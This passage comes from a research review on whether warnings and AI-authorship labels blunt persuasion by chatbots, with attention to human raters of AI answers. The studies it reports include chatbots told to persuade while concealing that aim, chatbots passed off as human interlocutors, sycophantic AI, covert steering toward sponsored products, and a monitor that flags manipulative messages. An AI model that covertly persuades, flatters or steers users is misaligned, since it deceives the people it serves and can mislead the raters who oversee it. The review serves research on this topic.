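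Advance agreement also seems to disappear once people receive the message. McGuire and Millman measured some participants' opinions before the message and others' after it. Warned people leaned toward the message by 0.24 beforehand, but afterward they did not differ from unwarned people who had read it. Raters give their verdicts after reading an answer, so this kind of agreement may do them little harm. It could matter more if an interface announced that a highly rated expert system was about to argue for option B, then asked for a provisional judgment before showing the argument.

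The wording of a warning may matter for the same reason. A summary of Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, advises telling people which view is under threat and getting them to think about the specific issue, without distracting them or making them feel gullible. By that standard, "Many raters have fallen for this" would be a poor warning and "Check the third step before you decide" a better one, although whoever writes such a specific instruction has already done part of the rater's checking.

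### Warnings and rebuttals against misinformation

Persuasion experiments mostly concern opinions, but Walter and Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of attempts to correct misinformation, compared forewarnings with rebuttals of false claims. Forewarnings had an average effect of r = .16 and rebuttals r = .38, where r is the correlation between receiving either kind of correction and believing the misinformation less.

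With groups of equal size, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.32 standard deviations for forewarnings and 0.82 for rebuttals. The effect of forewarnings is close to the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found for attitudes, and to the r of .18 that an earlier meta-analysis by Benoit (1998) found in 12 persuasion experiments. So warnings appear to have a modest effect on beliefs about facts as well as on opinions. Rebuttals had a considerably larger effect, but some of the gap may be because the two kinds of correction were largely tested in different experiments with different claims.

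Rebuttals have an advantage over warnings because they explain what is wrong with a particular claim, rather than leaving people to find the fault themselves. But a developer who could write an accurate rebuttal of each wrong answer would already know which answers were wrong, and would hardly need the rater. Inoculation is meant to avoid this problem by adding a rebuttal to the forewarning.

### A person with no view to defend

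The people in these experiments already disagreed with the message, but raters often have no opinion about the question they are judging. For example, a rater might have to decide whether two drugs are safe to take together, having never heard of either, after reading a warning that the next answer will try to convince people that they are safe.

This rater has no view to bolster. The rater could counterargue, but has few facts to argue with and can mainly ask general questions, such as whether the answer cites a study or explains how the drugs interact. Reactance could still occur, because a person can resent pressure without having chosen a side. It would push the rater toward saying the drugs are dangerous, whether or not they are. Persuasion knowledge applies best here, since it concerns the persuader and the tactics. The rater might notice that the answer sounds certain but gives no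 source, and look the drugs up. Whether that leads to a correct verdict depends on the rater having the time and means to check.

The existing evidence hardly tests this case. Wood and Quinn estimated how likely participants were to hold an attitude before each experiment, and found that this made no significant difference to the effect of warnings. But they included only messages that opposed participants' views, so few participants could have had no view at all. They also had little data on factual questions. Four of the experiments that measured attitudes after the message used topics with a single factual answer, and all four warned of persuasive intent. In two of them, warnings reduced persuasion by about half a standard deviation, and in the other two they had almost no effect.

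A developer could have raters write down their own answer before they see the model's, so that they have a position to defend. The experiments on important topics suggest that a warning might then have more effect, at least if raters care about the answer they wrote. The warning would help protect a correct answer from a persuasive error by the model, but it could also make raters keep a wrong answer when the model is right.

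The warning also gives this rater very little information about the drugs. If every answer in a batch carries the same one, the warning gives no reason to trust one answer less than another. It can help the rater tell right answers from wrong ones only by changing what they do next, for example by prompting them to look up the drug interaction they would otherwise not have checked.

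## Labels saying that an AI wrote the text

Unlike a forewarning, an AI-authorship label doesn't alert readers to an attempt to persuade them or identify the position taken in the text. It also gives no information about whether anyone checked the text, what instructions the AI had, or how often that AI makes mistakes. An accurate summary of a drug trial and an invented one can carry the same label.

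Most research on labels concerns people reading news, political messages or health advice, who may not know whether an AI wrote the text. Raters usually know that they are judging an AI's output, so a label would mostly remind them of it. Experiments with ordinary readers may therefore overstate a label's effect on raters.

### Why lawmakers chose labels

People struggle to tell AI-written text from human writing, and Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* explains that this makes it easier for misinformation and influence campaigns to succeed. A small group could flood a website with AI-written messages that look like the separate opinions of many citizens. Readers would know from a label that an AI wrote the messages, and supporters of labeling hope it would also make people read more critically.

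Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Stanford HAI summarizes it as requiring anyone who deploys AI-generated or AI-manipulated content to label it as such. Members of the US Congress proposed similar rules in 2023, in the Senate's AI Labeling Act and the House's AI Disclosure Act, but Congress passed neither.

Labels can be useful even if they don't protect anyone from persuasion. For instance, they let people avoid AI-written text if they want to. Some also hope that labels will make readers more critical, and researchers have tested whether they do.

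### Whether a label makes a message less persuasive

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four policies and varied only what they said about its author. The policies concerned geoengineering, drug importation, salaries for college athletes, and the liability of social media platforms. The team chose these less discussed and less divisive subjects because people without firm views are easier to persuade, which gave the labels a larger effect to reduce.

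Gallegos and colleagues (2025, preprint) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one message for each policy, using evidence and expert endorsements, and edited the text only to correct factual errors. They recruited participants in July 2024 through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers.

One group read that the information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", and another read that it came from a human policy expert with the same training. The third group read the information with no source named. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the message.

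Across the two labeled groups, 92.0% of participants believed the label. In the AI-label group, 94.6% thought an AI had written the message, and in the human-label group, 89.3% thought a person had. The messages were persuasive, moving people's views by 9.74 points on average, but the labels did not significantly change this effect. In the table, a negative number means that people shown the AI label ended up less supportive of the policy than the comparison group.

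| AI label compared with | Difference in support (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.11 | −1.73 to +1.96 |
| Human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to +0.80 |
| No label, without people who disbelieved their label | −0.09 | −1.96 to +1.78 |
| Human label, without people who disbelieved their label | −1.82 | −3.74 to +0.10 |

The comparison with no label matters most for the law, because human writing would normally carry no label under these proposals. Its confidence interval is consistent with a small effect, but the data do not fit well with a reduction of more than about 1.7 of the 9.74 points, or roughly a sixth. Labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was, how confident they were in their opinion, or whether they intended to share the message.

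Older participants were an exception, reacting more negatively to the AI label than to the human label by an estimated 3.13 points (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 5.80). This doesn't match the paper's abstract, which lists age among the characteristics that made no difference. The evidence for an age effect is modest, since the p-value was 0.044 after correcting for the five characteristics tested, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The result also compares the AI label with a human label, so it doesn't show that older people would discount an AI-labeled message more than an unlabeled one.

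The word "expert" makes the null result harder to interpret, because the AI label may have lowered people's trust while the claim of expertise raised it, leaving no overall change. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a later experiment with 2,610 people, makes this less likely. It tested a basic notice that the system was an AI, alongside stronger labels, on people who received advice from a sycophantic AI (one that tends to flatter and agree with its users). The basic notice produced results statistically indistinguishable from those with no label.

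Gallegos and colleagues also corrected factual errors in their messages, so their experiment did not test what a label does when a persuasive message is wrong.

### Chatbots that people took for human experts

If knowing that they are talking to an AI makes people resist persuasion, an AI presented as a human should persuade them more. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. About half believed a conspiracy theory, and the others held another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. GPT-4o argued against each person's belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the AI wrote in a human-like style.

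Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other beliefs by 5. Neither the description of the speaker nor the writing style made a significant difference. The reported Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favor one statistical model over another, was about 518,000 in favor of a model without these two variables. But that comparison removed six terms from the model at once, including all the interactions involving them, so it doesn't measure the evidence about the label alone.

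The "expert" label did not say that the expert was human. In their comments at the end, 45% of the people who received it wrote as if they had spoken to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. The result stayed the same when the team left out the people who suspected an AI. Even so, the contrast between the two groups was weaker than it would have been with "AI" and "human" labels.

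Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, tested a stronger contrast and found a difference. They recruited people in the United States and Britain who had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 debated the theory with them for three rounds. One group knew it was an AI. Another group believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, and the researchers supported the deception with backstories, delays and occasional spelling mistakes. A control group chatted with the AI about the fire department. The final sample had 554 people.

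Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label. The researchers had predicted the opposite because they thought people would feel less pressured by a machine. Participants found the supposed human more neutral and less threatening to their freedom. The difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for part of the gap.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers excluded 87 people in the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a person. These people may have been more skeptical in general, and the researchers did not exclude similar skeptics from the AI-label group. On the harsh assumption that all 87 would have kept their original confidence, a rough calculation from the published figures shrinks the gap from 5.9 points to about 1.7. Ballot and colleagues found no differences in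 age, education or initial belief, but these are poor indicators of how skeptical a person is.

Neither experiment included a chatbot with no label. Ballot and colleagues' result could mean that knowing an AI wrote the arguments made them less persuasive, or that people gave extra trust to a fictitious journalist or social worker. Only the first explanation would make an AI label a defense. In both experiments the AI was also arguing against poorly supported beliefs, so a label that reduced its influence would have left people with more false beliefs.

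### What readers think of the author

Labels have clearer effects on what readers think of a person who used AI. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as an apology letter, a campaign speech, a news report and a passage from a novel. Participants rated each text's supposed author on trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and said how much they wanted further contact with that person. The researchers then told them that an AI had written or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, highlighted the sentences attributed to AI, and asked for the ratings again. In fact, AI had written all the texts, and a person had only lightly edited them.

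People rated the author of a text, were told that AI had written a certain share of it, and then rated the author again. Across 990 evaluations, ratings on all five measures fell further as the announced share rose. Trust, caring and likability fell most in messages between people, such as a letter of encouragement to a friend in the hospital. The text was the same both times, so its quality cannot explain the drop. However, people who rate an author again right after such an announcement can easily guess that the researchers expect a change.

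Some of the participants' reasons for reacting negatively had little to do with accuracy. In 103 comments they complained that the author had made too little effort, and in 71 they missed human warmth or sincerity. One reader lowered a rating because the text now seemed to lack "a soul". But the largest group of negative comments, 144, concerned the author's credibility and expertise, including doubts about whether the author had checked what the AI wrote. People who were more skilled with AI reacted less negatively, and some thought better of an author for using it well.

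In 13 earlier experiments, Schilke and Reimann found the same loss of trust in people and organizations that disclosed using AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026), which summarizes that work, also describes a study by Rae in which readers thought that people who used AI were less qualified and had made less effort, but trusted the quality of the text just as much.

People who rate AI outputs have no human author to be disappointed in. If an AI model writes an apology letter as a test exercise, nobody has pretended to be sorry. Most of the complaints that Nakano and colleagues collected would therefore not apply, although doubts about whether anyone checked the text still would.

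### Whether readers think the text is accurate

Perceived accuracy is closer to what raters judge, and the evidence on it is mixed. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work), designed to look like a page from the BBC's news site. The sample was unusually good for this subject because it came from a panel recruited by randomly selecting addresses, rather than from volunteers. For half the participants, the article ended with a small "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label was in line with existing and proposed rules in the EU, the United States and China.

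The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy (−0.022 points, p = 0.616) or on general worry about misinformation. The drop in perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between articles that argued for basic income and articles that gave both sides.

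The loss could be useful skepticism if it were larger for false texts, but Wang and colleagues used only one topic and did not compare true with false information. Altay and Gilardi made that comparison with news headlines. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports that in their study, an "AI-generated" label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written them. This drop across all headlines looks like a change in response bias rather than better discernment. Altay and Gilardi think readers took the label to mean that an AI had produced the headline without human supervision.

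A Chinese experiment from 2024 had a worse result. Its 433 participants rated the credibility of eight short science posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social media site. GPT-4 had written the posts from material on an official website that debunks rumors. Four were correct, and four each presented a rumor as science. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some posts would be wrong.

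With the notice, people rated the correct posts as less credible, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and the false posts as more credible. This narrowed the gap between the two ratings, which a label should widen. People with more negative attitudes toward AI lowered their ratings of the correct posts more. In one of the two subject areas, they also raised their ratings of the false posts less, but still raised them.

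The researchers suggest that the notice made readers think of AI as objective, which raised ratings of false claims that sounded factual, and also as cold, which lowered ratings of explanations. They did not test this. A simpler possibility is that the notice made people less sure of their own judgment and pulled their ratings toward the middle. The researchers had chosen correct posts that scored above 3.5 in a trial run and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so a drift toward 3 would lower ratings of the correct posts and raise ratings of the false ones. The false posts' low scores also mean that they weren't very convincing, so the result may not apply to the wrong answers that fool raters. The study used only eight posts in two subject areas and needs repeating before anyone relies on its finding.

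Readers may also pay less attention to a text once they know that an AI wrote it. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), a conference abstract, reports an experiment in which 1,500 people read public health messages. When told at the start that an AI had written a message, people found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. This suggests that labels lead some people to read less closely, although supporters of labels expect the opposite. A rater who reads less closely could miss an obvious error.

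### How a label can lower trust and leave persuasion unchanged

These studies seem to conflict mostly because they measured different outcomes. Nakano and colleagues measured opinions of an author, Altay and Gilardi measured perceived accuracy, and Gallegos and colleagues mainly measured changes in attitude. A reader can think less of a person for using AI, consider the text a little less reliable, and still be persuaded by its argument for paying college athletes. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* describes one study in which readers trusted AI-labeled articles less even though they rated them accurate and fair.

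Wang and colleagues' experiment is especially helpful because the same people answered questions about both accuracy and support. Its result fits this separation, but it is weaker evidence about persuasion than it appears. Everyone read an article and nobody stated their support beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show that the articles changed anyone's mind. If they didn't, a label had no persuasion to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring support before and after reading.

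Gallegos and colleagues found no significant effect on perceived accuracy, while Wang and colleagues did. The word "expert", the larger British sample, or the difference between a news article and an advocacy message might explain this. Some studies do find that labels reduce persuasion. Ji and Zhang, as summarized in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, found that an "AI-written" label made messages correcting health misinformation less persuasive. Ballot and colleagues' result is similar if one accepts the exclusions. Both studies concern health, where people have more at stake and may pay more attention to who is advising them.

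For training an AI, a label's effect on perceived accuracy matters more than its effect on attitudes, because scoring an answer for correctness is much more like judging whether an article is accurate than deciding whether to support basic income. So a label could change raters' scores even if it doesn't make anyone harder to persuade. The existing studies give little reason to expect labels to help raters tell true answers from false ones. The two that compared true and false content found either that labels made both less credible or that they narrowed the gap in credibility between them.

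### Why labels do so little against persuasion

Many participants in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues learned from the label that an AI had written the message. Without a label, 31% thought that an AI had written it, 39% thought that a person had, and the rest were unsure. The label raised the first figure to 94.6%, but support for the policies hardly changed. This suggests that the label's small effect wasn't due to readers already assuming that an AI wrote the text. Schilke and Reimann's experiments also count against that explanation, because disclosure reduced trust whether or not people already suspected AI, as *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes.

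Familiarity with AI may weaken the label's effect on perceived accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short explanation of generative AI before the article. The published estimates imply that the label then lowered perceived accuracy by only about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 among people who had read no explanation. The researchers had expected the explanation to strengthen the effect, and they suggest that people found the label less strange after reading that news organizations already use AI. Raters work with AI every day, so the label should surprise them even less.

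Another explanation is that persuasion depends mostly on the arguments, whoever makes them. Boissin and colleagues favor this view because the AI's case against a conspiracy theory worked about equally well under either description. Gallegos and colleagues also note that their messages were logical and full of evidence, which may make people less concerned about the author. Ji and Zhang's results fit too, since strong arguments partly made up for the loss of persuasiveness under an AI label. But the Boissin and Gallegos teams did not compare strong arguments with weak ones, so their experiments cannot show that argument strength was the reason. Ballot and colleagues gave the AI the same instructions under both labels and still found a difference, which suggests that the speaker's identity can also matter.

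If this explanation is right, labels will help least against the answers that people most need protection from. In Wen and colleagues' study, invented statistics looked like a strong argument to an evaluator who knew that a model had written the answer.

The label also carries little information about accuracy. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new information arrives, makes this precise:

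odds of being correct after seeing the label = odds before × P(label | correct) / P(label | wrong)

The fraction compares how often correct texts carry the label with how often wrong ones do. Suppose a news feed contains 100 human-written texts, 90 of them correct, and 100 AI-written texts, 80 of them correct. A reader who knows these rates should give a text an 85% chance of being correct before learning who wrote it, and an 80% chance after learning that an AI did. The label justifies this small loss of confidence, but the reader can't tell from it which 20 AI-written texts are wrong. In a rater's queue, where every answer carries the label, the fraction is 1, so the label should not change the rater's confidence.

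With images, authorship does bear on truth. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in what the images implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. A photograph of a flooded airport is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there. Learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence, whereas learning that an AI wrote an argument for importing drugs doesn't make the argument any better or worse.

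Lack of information is probably not the whole explanation either. In the experiment on sycophantic AI, some labels told people about the sycophancy as well as the AI authorship. These labels made people trust the AI slightly less and consider it less objective, but they had only a limited effect on how far people followed its advice.

An authorship label would have more effect on raters who judge human and AI answers together. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read profiles of Airbnb hosts, all written by humans. Saying that an AI had written a profile lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. The paper also describes an "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on some disputed content makes items without a warning more credible.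 If a developer asked raters to compare a model's answer with a person's and labeled only the model's, raters might favor the person's answer for a reason unrelated to correctness. Hiding the authorship of both answers would avoid that problem.

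## Warnings that an AI has been told to persuade

In 2026, two research teams warned people before a conversation with a chatbot that it had been told to persuade them. Both teams reported that the warning roughly halved how much the chatbot changed people's minds. A third team told people that the chatbot was politically biased against them, which reduced persuasion by about a quarter. But in an experiment with AI writing assistants, warnings reportedly made no difference.

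### An AI label compared with an intent warning

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label and an intent warning in the same experiment. They recruited 1,500 British adults through Prolific in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply. Each person rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and then rated the policy again. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the policies from an earlier British experiment led by Hackenburg, choosing ones on which chatbots had been especially persuasive so that there would be an effect for a warning to reduce.

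The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to argue for the policy with facts, studies and expert opinions, and to hide its goal of persuading. One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a notice that their conversation partner was a chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least 10 seconds, and a banner repeated the notice during the chat.

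The third group saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit this. The card also named the position the chatbot would defend and quoted part of the instructions word for word. The chatbot received no information about which group a person was in, so it could not adapt its arguments to the group.

| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent warning |
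|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the chatbot's position (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| People who said they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| People who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. An ordinary test may find no significant difference only because there is too little data. Before the experiment, they set the smallest effect that would matter at 3.7 points in either direction. After adjusting for people's initial support and for the policy, they estimated that the label changed persuasion by 0.06 points (90% confidence interval −1.97 to +2.08). The whole interval lies within the 3.7-point limit, so the label had at most a small effect.

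The intent warning reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). This is a quarter of a standard deviation, less than the 0.38 that Wood and Quinn found in older experiments. The warning still removed half of the persuasion because the chatbot had moved people by only about half a standard deviation.

The estimated reduction appeared on all 60 policies, but this is weaker evidence of a consistent effect than it seems, because each policy had only about eight people per group and the statistical model pulled the separate estimates toward the overall average. The researchers also did a simpler and more convincing check, splitting the policies into a more persuadable and a less persuadable half. The warning reduced persuasion by 7.62 points in one half and 6.16 in the other.

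In older research, Wood and Quinn found that warnings had practically no effect when the topic had little personal importance. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants resisted persuasion even though they rated the importance of their policy at only about 43 out of 100. The newer result is more encouraging for raters, but the comparison is loose because a policy can affect someone who doesn't consider it important.

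### What people did after the warning

Nearly everyone knew that they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label. Of the people who saw no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. People did learn something from the intent warning. Afterward, those who had received it were more aware than the label group that the chatbot had tried to influence them, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also found the conversation more manipulative (by 0.62 points) and reported more counterarguing (by 0.49 points). Anger did not rise significantly and stayed near the bottom of the scale, which is some evidence against reactance as the explanation.

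The counterarguing score combined three questions about whether people looked for flaws in the arguments, argued back in their heads, and thought of information that contradicted the chatbot. A developer would want a rater to look for flaws, but the combined score doesn't distinguish this from defending an existing opinion.

People answered these questions after giving their final opinion, so some may have said they counterargued because they noticed they hadn't changed their minds. The chat messages are better evidence because people wrote them beforehand. Warned people used phrases such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" about twice as often. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who got no disclosure (3.4 versus 3.0), so they didn't resist by ending the chat early.

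People who initially opposed a policy counterargued more in every group, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the warning increased counterarguing more among opponents than among supporters. A warning might therefore work on a rater with no view to defend, although someone who rates a policy at 50 may have mixed feelings about it rather than no opinion.

The researchers also ran the chatbot's statements through an automated fact-checker, which found 12,681 checkable claims and rated 95.7% of them as more likely accurate than not, so the warning mostly reduced the influence of true information. When Hackenburg's team developed this fact-checking method, its accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

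Some of that reduction was reasonable. Suppose a chatbot gives someone seven facts in favor of a policy. Those facts are much weaker evidence for the policy if the chatbot would have left out any unfavorable ones than if it chose them impartially. An intent warning gives people a reason to discount an argument even when each fact in it is true. But the experiment had no standard for how much they should have discounted it, so it cannot show whether a shift of 6.3 points was closer to the right amount than a shift of 12.6.

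The warning combined the chatbot's goal, its method and its instruction to hide the goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that they cannot tell which part had the effect. People might have reacted mostly to the secrecy, and that reaction wouldn't apply to a rater who already knows why the model is there.

### Warning people about AI in general

Someone had to know and disclose the chatbot's instructions to write that warning. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning that anyone could attach to any chatbot. Their paper, dated September 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

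The general warning said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It did not say that this had happened in the reader's own conversation. A specific warning added that the AI had instructions to persuade the reader, and in which direction.

In the first study, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The main outcome averaged participants' answers to four housing questions with their choice between two organizations for a $100 donation. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with xAI's Grok 4.5. Both studies compared people who saw a warning with people who didn't.

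| Study and warning | Effect on attitude (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Second study, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to +0.04 |
| Second study, general and specific warning | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%) across both studies, which had 3,208 people in total. The general warning alone reduced it by an estimated 45.9%.

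The researchers detected no difference between the general and the specific warning (p = 0.86). If the two work equally well, people could protect themselves without knowing anything about a particular chatbot's instructions. But the second study's estimates are imprecise, and the researchers did not run an equivalence test, so one warning could still be a few points better than the other.

The figure of 48.1% also depends on how the researchers combined their results. They expressed each reduction as a percentage of the change in the matching control group, then averaged the percentages. When they averaged points instead, the reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of the average control-group change of 8.42. That ratio is not a proper estimate because the two averages weight the topics differently and the control figure is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34). Still, it makes "about half"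 look less secure than the narrow confidence interval suggests.

### Why the control group's change is not a clean measure of persuasion

In Orchinik and Rand's studies, the AI usually argued against the person's first answer. It argued for a higher number if that answer was below 40 and for a lower number if it was above 60. For answers in between, the researchers chose the direction at random.

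This creates a problem because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Someone whose usual opinion is around 80 might set the slider to 90 the first time and 80 the second. The AI would have argued for a lower number, so the researchers would count those 10 points as movement in its direction, even if its arguments had no effect. Unusually high or low answers tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

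The comparison between warned and unwarned people remains sound, since the researchers assigned the warnings at random and both groups should drift equally. The 48.1% figure is harder to interpret. Suppose the unwarned group moves 8 points toward the AI's position, 3 of them from drift, and the warned group moves 4. The warning has then removed 50% of the observed change but 80% of the change the AI caused. If drift were the only problem, 48.1% would therefore underestimate the warning's effect. The researchers could have measured the drift with a group that answered the questions twice without hearing the AI's arguments.

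Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had no such group either, but their chatbot's position depended on the policy, not on the person's first answer. Average support started at about 50, so upward and downward drift should mostly have canceled out.

Orchinik and Rand also asked people how much they trusted generative AI. The warning lowered trust by an estimated 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.35 to +0.69). The researchers take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion without making them distrust AI in general. But someone can trust AI in general as much as before and still discount everything one chatbot tells them, right or wrong. The researchers call for studies of whether such warnings make people more discerning or only more skeptical.

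### When the chatbot had the experts on its side

A warning can also make people less persuaded by well-informed arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' view over three rounds, with instructions not to invent evidence.

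Before the conversation, some Republicans read that the AI's training data leaned left, and some Democrats read that it leaned right. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party. Another group read only that AI systems may contain some bias despite their developers' efforts, and a control group read nothing.

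Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder claim of party bias and by 0.86 points after the stronger one, so the claims reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. The share of people who completely gave up the belief was 34.4% in the control group and 22.1% after the stronger claim.

The same model talked to Democrats and Republicans, and the researchers found no significant difference in how the two groups responded to the stronger claim. People therefore became harder to persuade whether they read that the model leaned left or right, even though at least one of those descriptions was almost certainly wrong. Someone could use the same kind of warning to protect a false belief.

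In signal detection terms, this experiment measured the warning's effect on H, the acceptance of right answers, but not on F, the acceptance of wrong ones. The warning might have reduced the influence of false arguments even more, which would have improved discernment, but the experiment included no intentionally false arguments. The right answers are also less certain than those checked by a computer program's unit tests. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to determine the economists' consensus, and some of the beliefs, such as that the government should balance its budget like a household, are partly about values.

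In an AI model's comparison of the transcripts, people who had read the stronger claim wrote more and argued more, but were no more dismissive. As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, warned people engaged with the chatbot, but here they used the effort to hold on to a view that most experts reject. Trust in AI chatbots also fell slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations, unlike in Orchinik and Rand's studies.

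DiGiuseppe and Robison's general notice about bias had no detectable effect on persuasion, but Orchinik and Rand's general warning did. The wording may explain the difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice described bias as an accident that developers try to correct, while Orchinik and Rand's participants read that somebody might deliberately use the AI to manipulate them, which is a clearer reason to be on guard. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different topics and arguments.

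### Warnings that failed with AI writing assistants

People can also absorb an opinion from an AI while they write. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment by Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who used an assistant that favored one side were twice as likely as people without AI help to agree with that side in their paragraph, and more likely to say they held the same opinion.

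Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later studied slanted autocomplete, which suggests the next words as a person types. More than 2,500 people took part, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Their attitudes shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The suggestions had more influence than the same arguments presented as a list.

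The team warned some people before they wrote and others afterward. "Nothing helped," Naaman told Scientific American, adding that people's attitudes still shifted. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's warned participants also shifted, by 6.3 points, so a shift alone doesn't distinguish this result from those of the chatbot experiments. But the magazine reports that the warnings did not reduce the effect at all. Without a confidence interval for the difference between warned and unwarned people, it is hard to tell how strongly this contradicts the other studies. A reduction of a quarter would be only about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, which an experiment could easily miss.

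The warnings may have failed because autocomplete doesn't look like persuasion. People talking to a chatbot can see which arguments come from it and answer them, but a suggested phrase becomes part of the writer's own paragraph once they accept it. In Waldron's article, Naaman says that writing with an assistant doesn't feel like being persuaded. Digital Watch reports the researchers' related explanation that people change their attitudes because they write the biased views themselves.

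This second explanation cannot be complete, because PsyPost reports that even people who accepted none of the suggested words shifted their attitudes. Perhaps reading the suggestions changed which arguments came to mind. Attention could also matter, because people are busy while they compose a paragraph, and in Wood and Quinn's meta-analysis, people who did another task after a warning showed no significant resistance.

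The warnings also differed in content. Scientific American describes a warning that the AI might expose people to misinformation, which is closer to DiGiuseppe and Robison's ineffective notice about bias than to a statement that a chatbot has been told to change someone's mind. An experiment that used the same warning with both a chatbot and autocomplete could separate the effect of the warning's content from the effect of the type of tool.

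Rating an answer is more like talking to a chatbot than using autocomplete, because the rater reads text they didn't write. Rating becomes more like using autocomplete if an AI drafts the rater's reasons.

Knowing about an attempt to influence a choice doesn't always stop it from working. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping experiment in which an AI promoted sponsored products. Fewer than one in four people noticed the steering, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its effect. In another experiment the paper cites, people who correctly recognized the steering still often chose the promoted product. Shoppers may not mind that a recommendation serves the seller if the product seems good enough.

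### Warnings during a conversation

People warned at the start of a long conversation may no longer be thinking about the warning when the AI makes a misleading suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a tool that warns people at that moment. A separate AI model checks each of the chatbot's messages for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favoritism toward a brand, and claims to human memories or feelings. When it detects one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the type of manipulation and asks the user a question to make them reflect.

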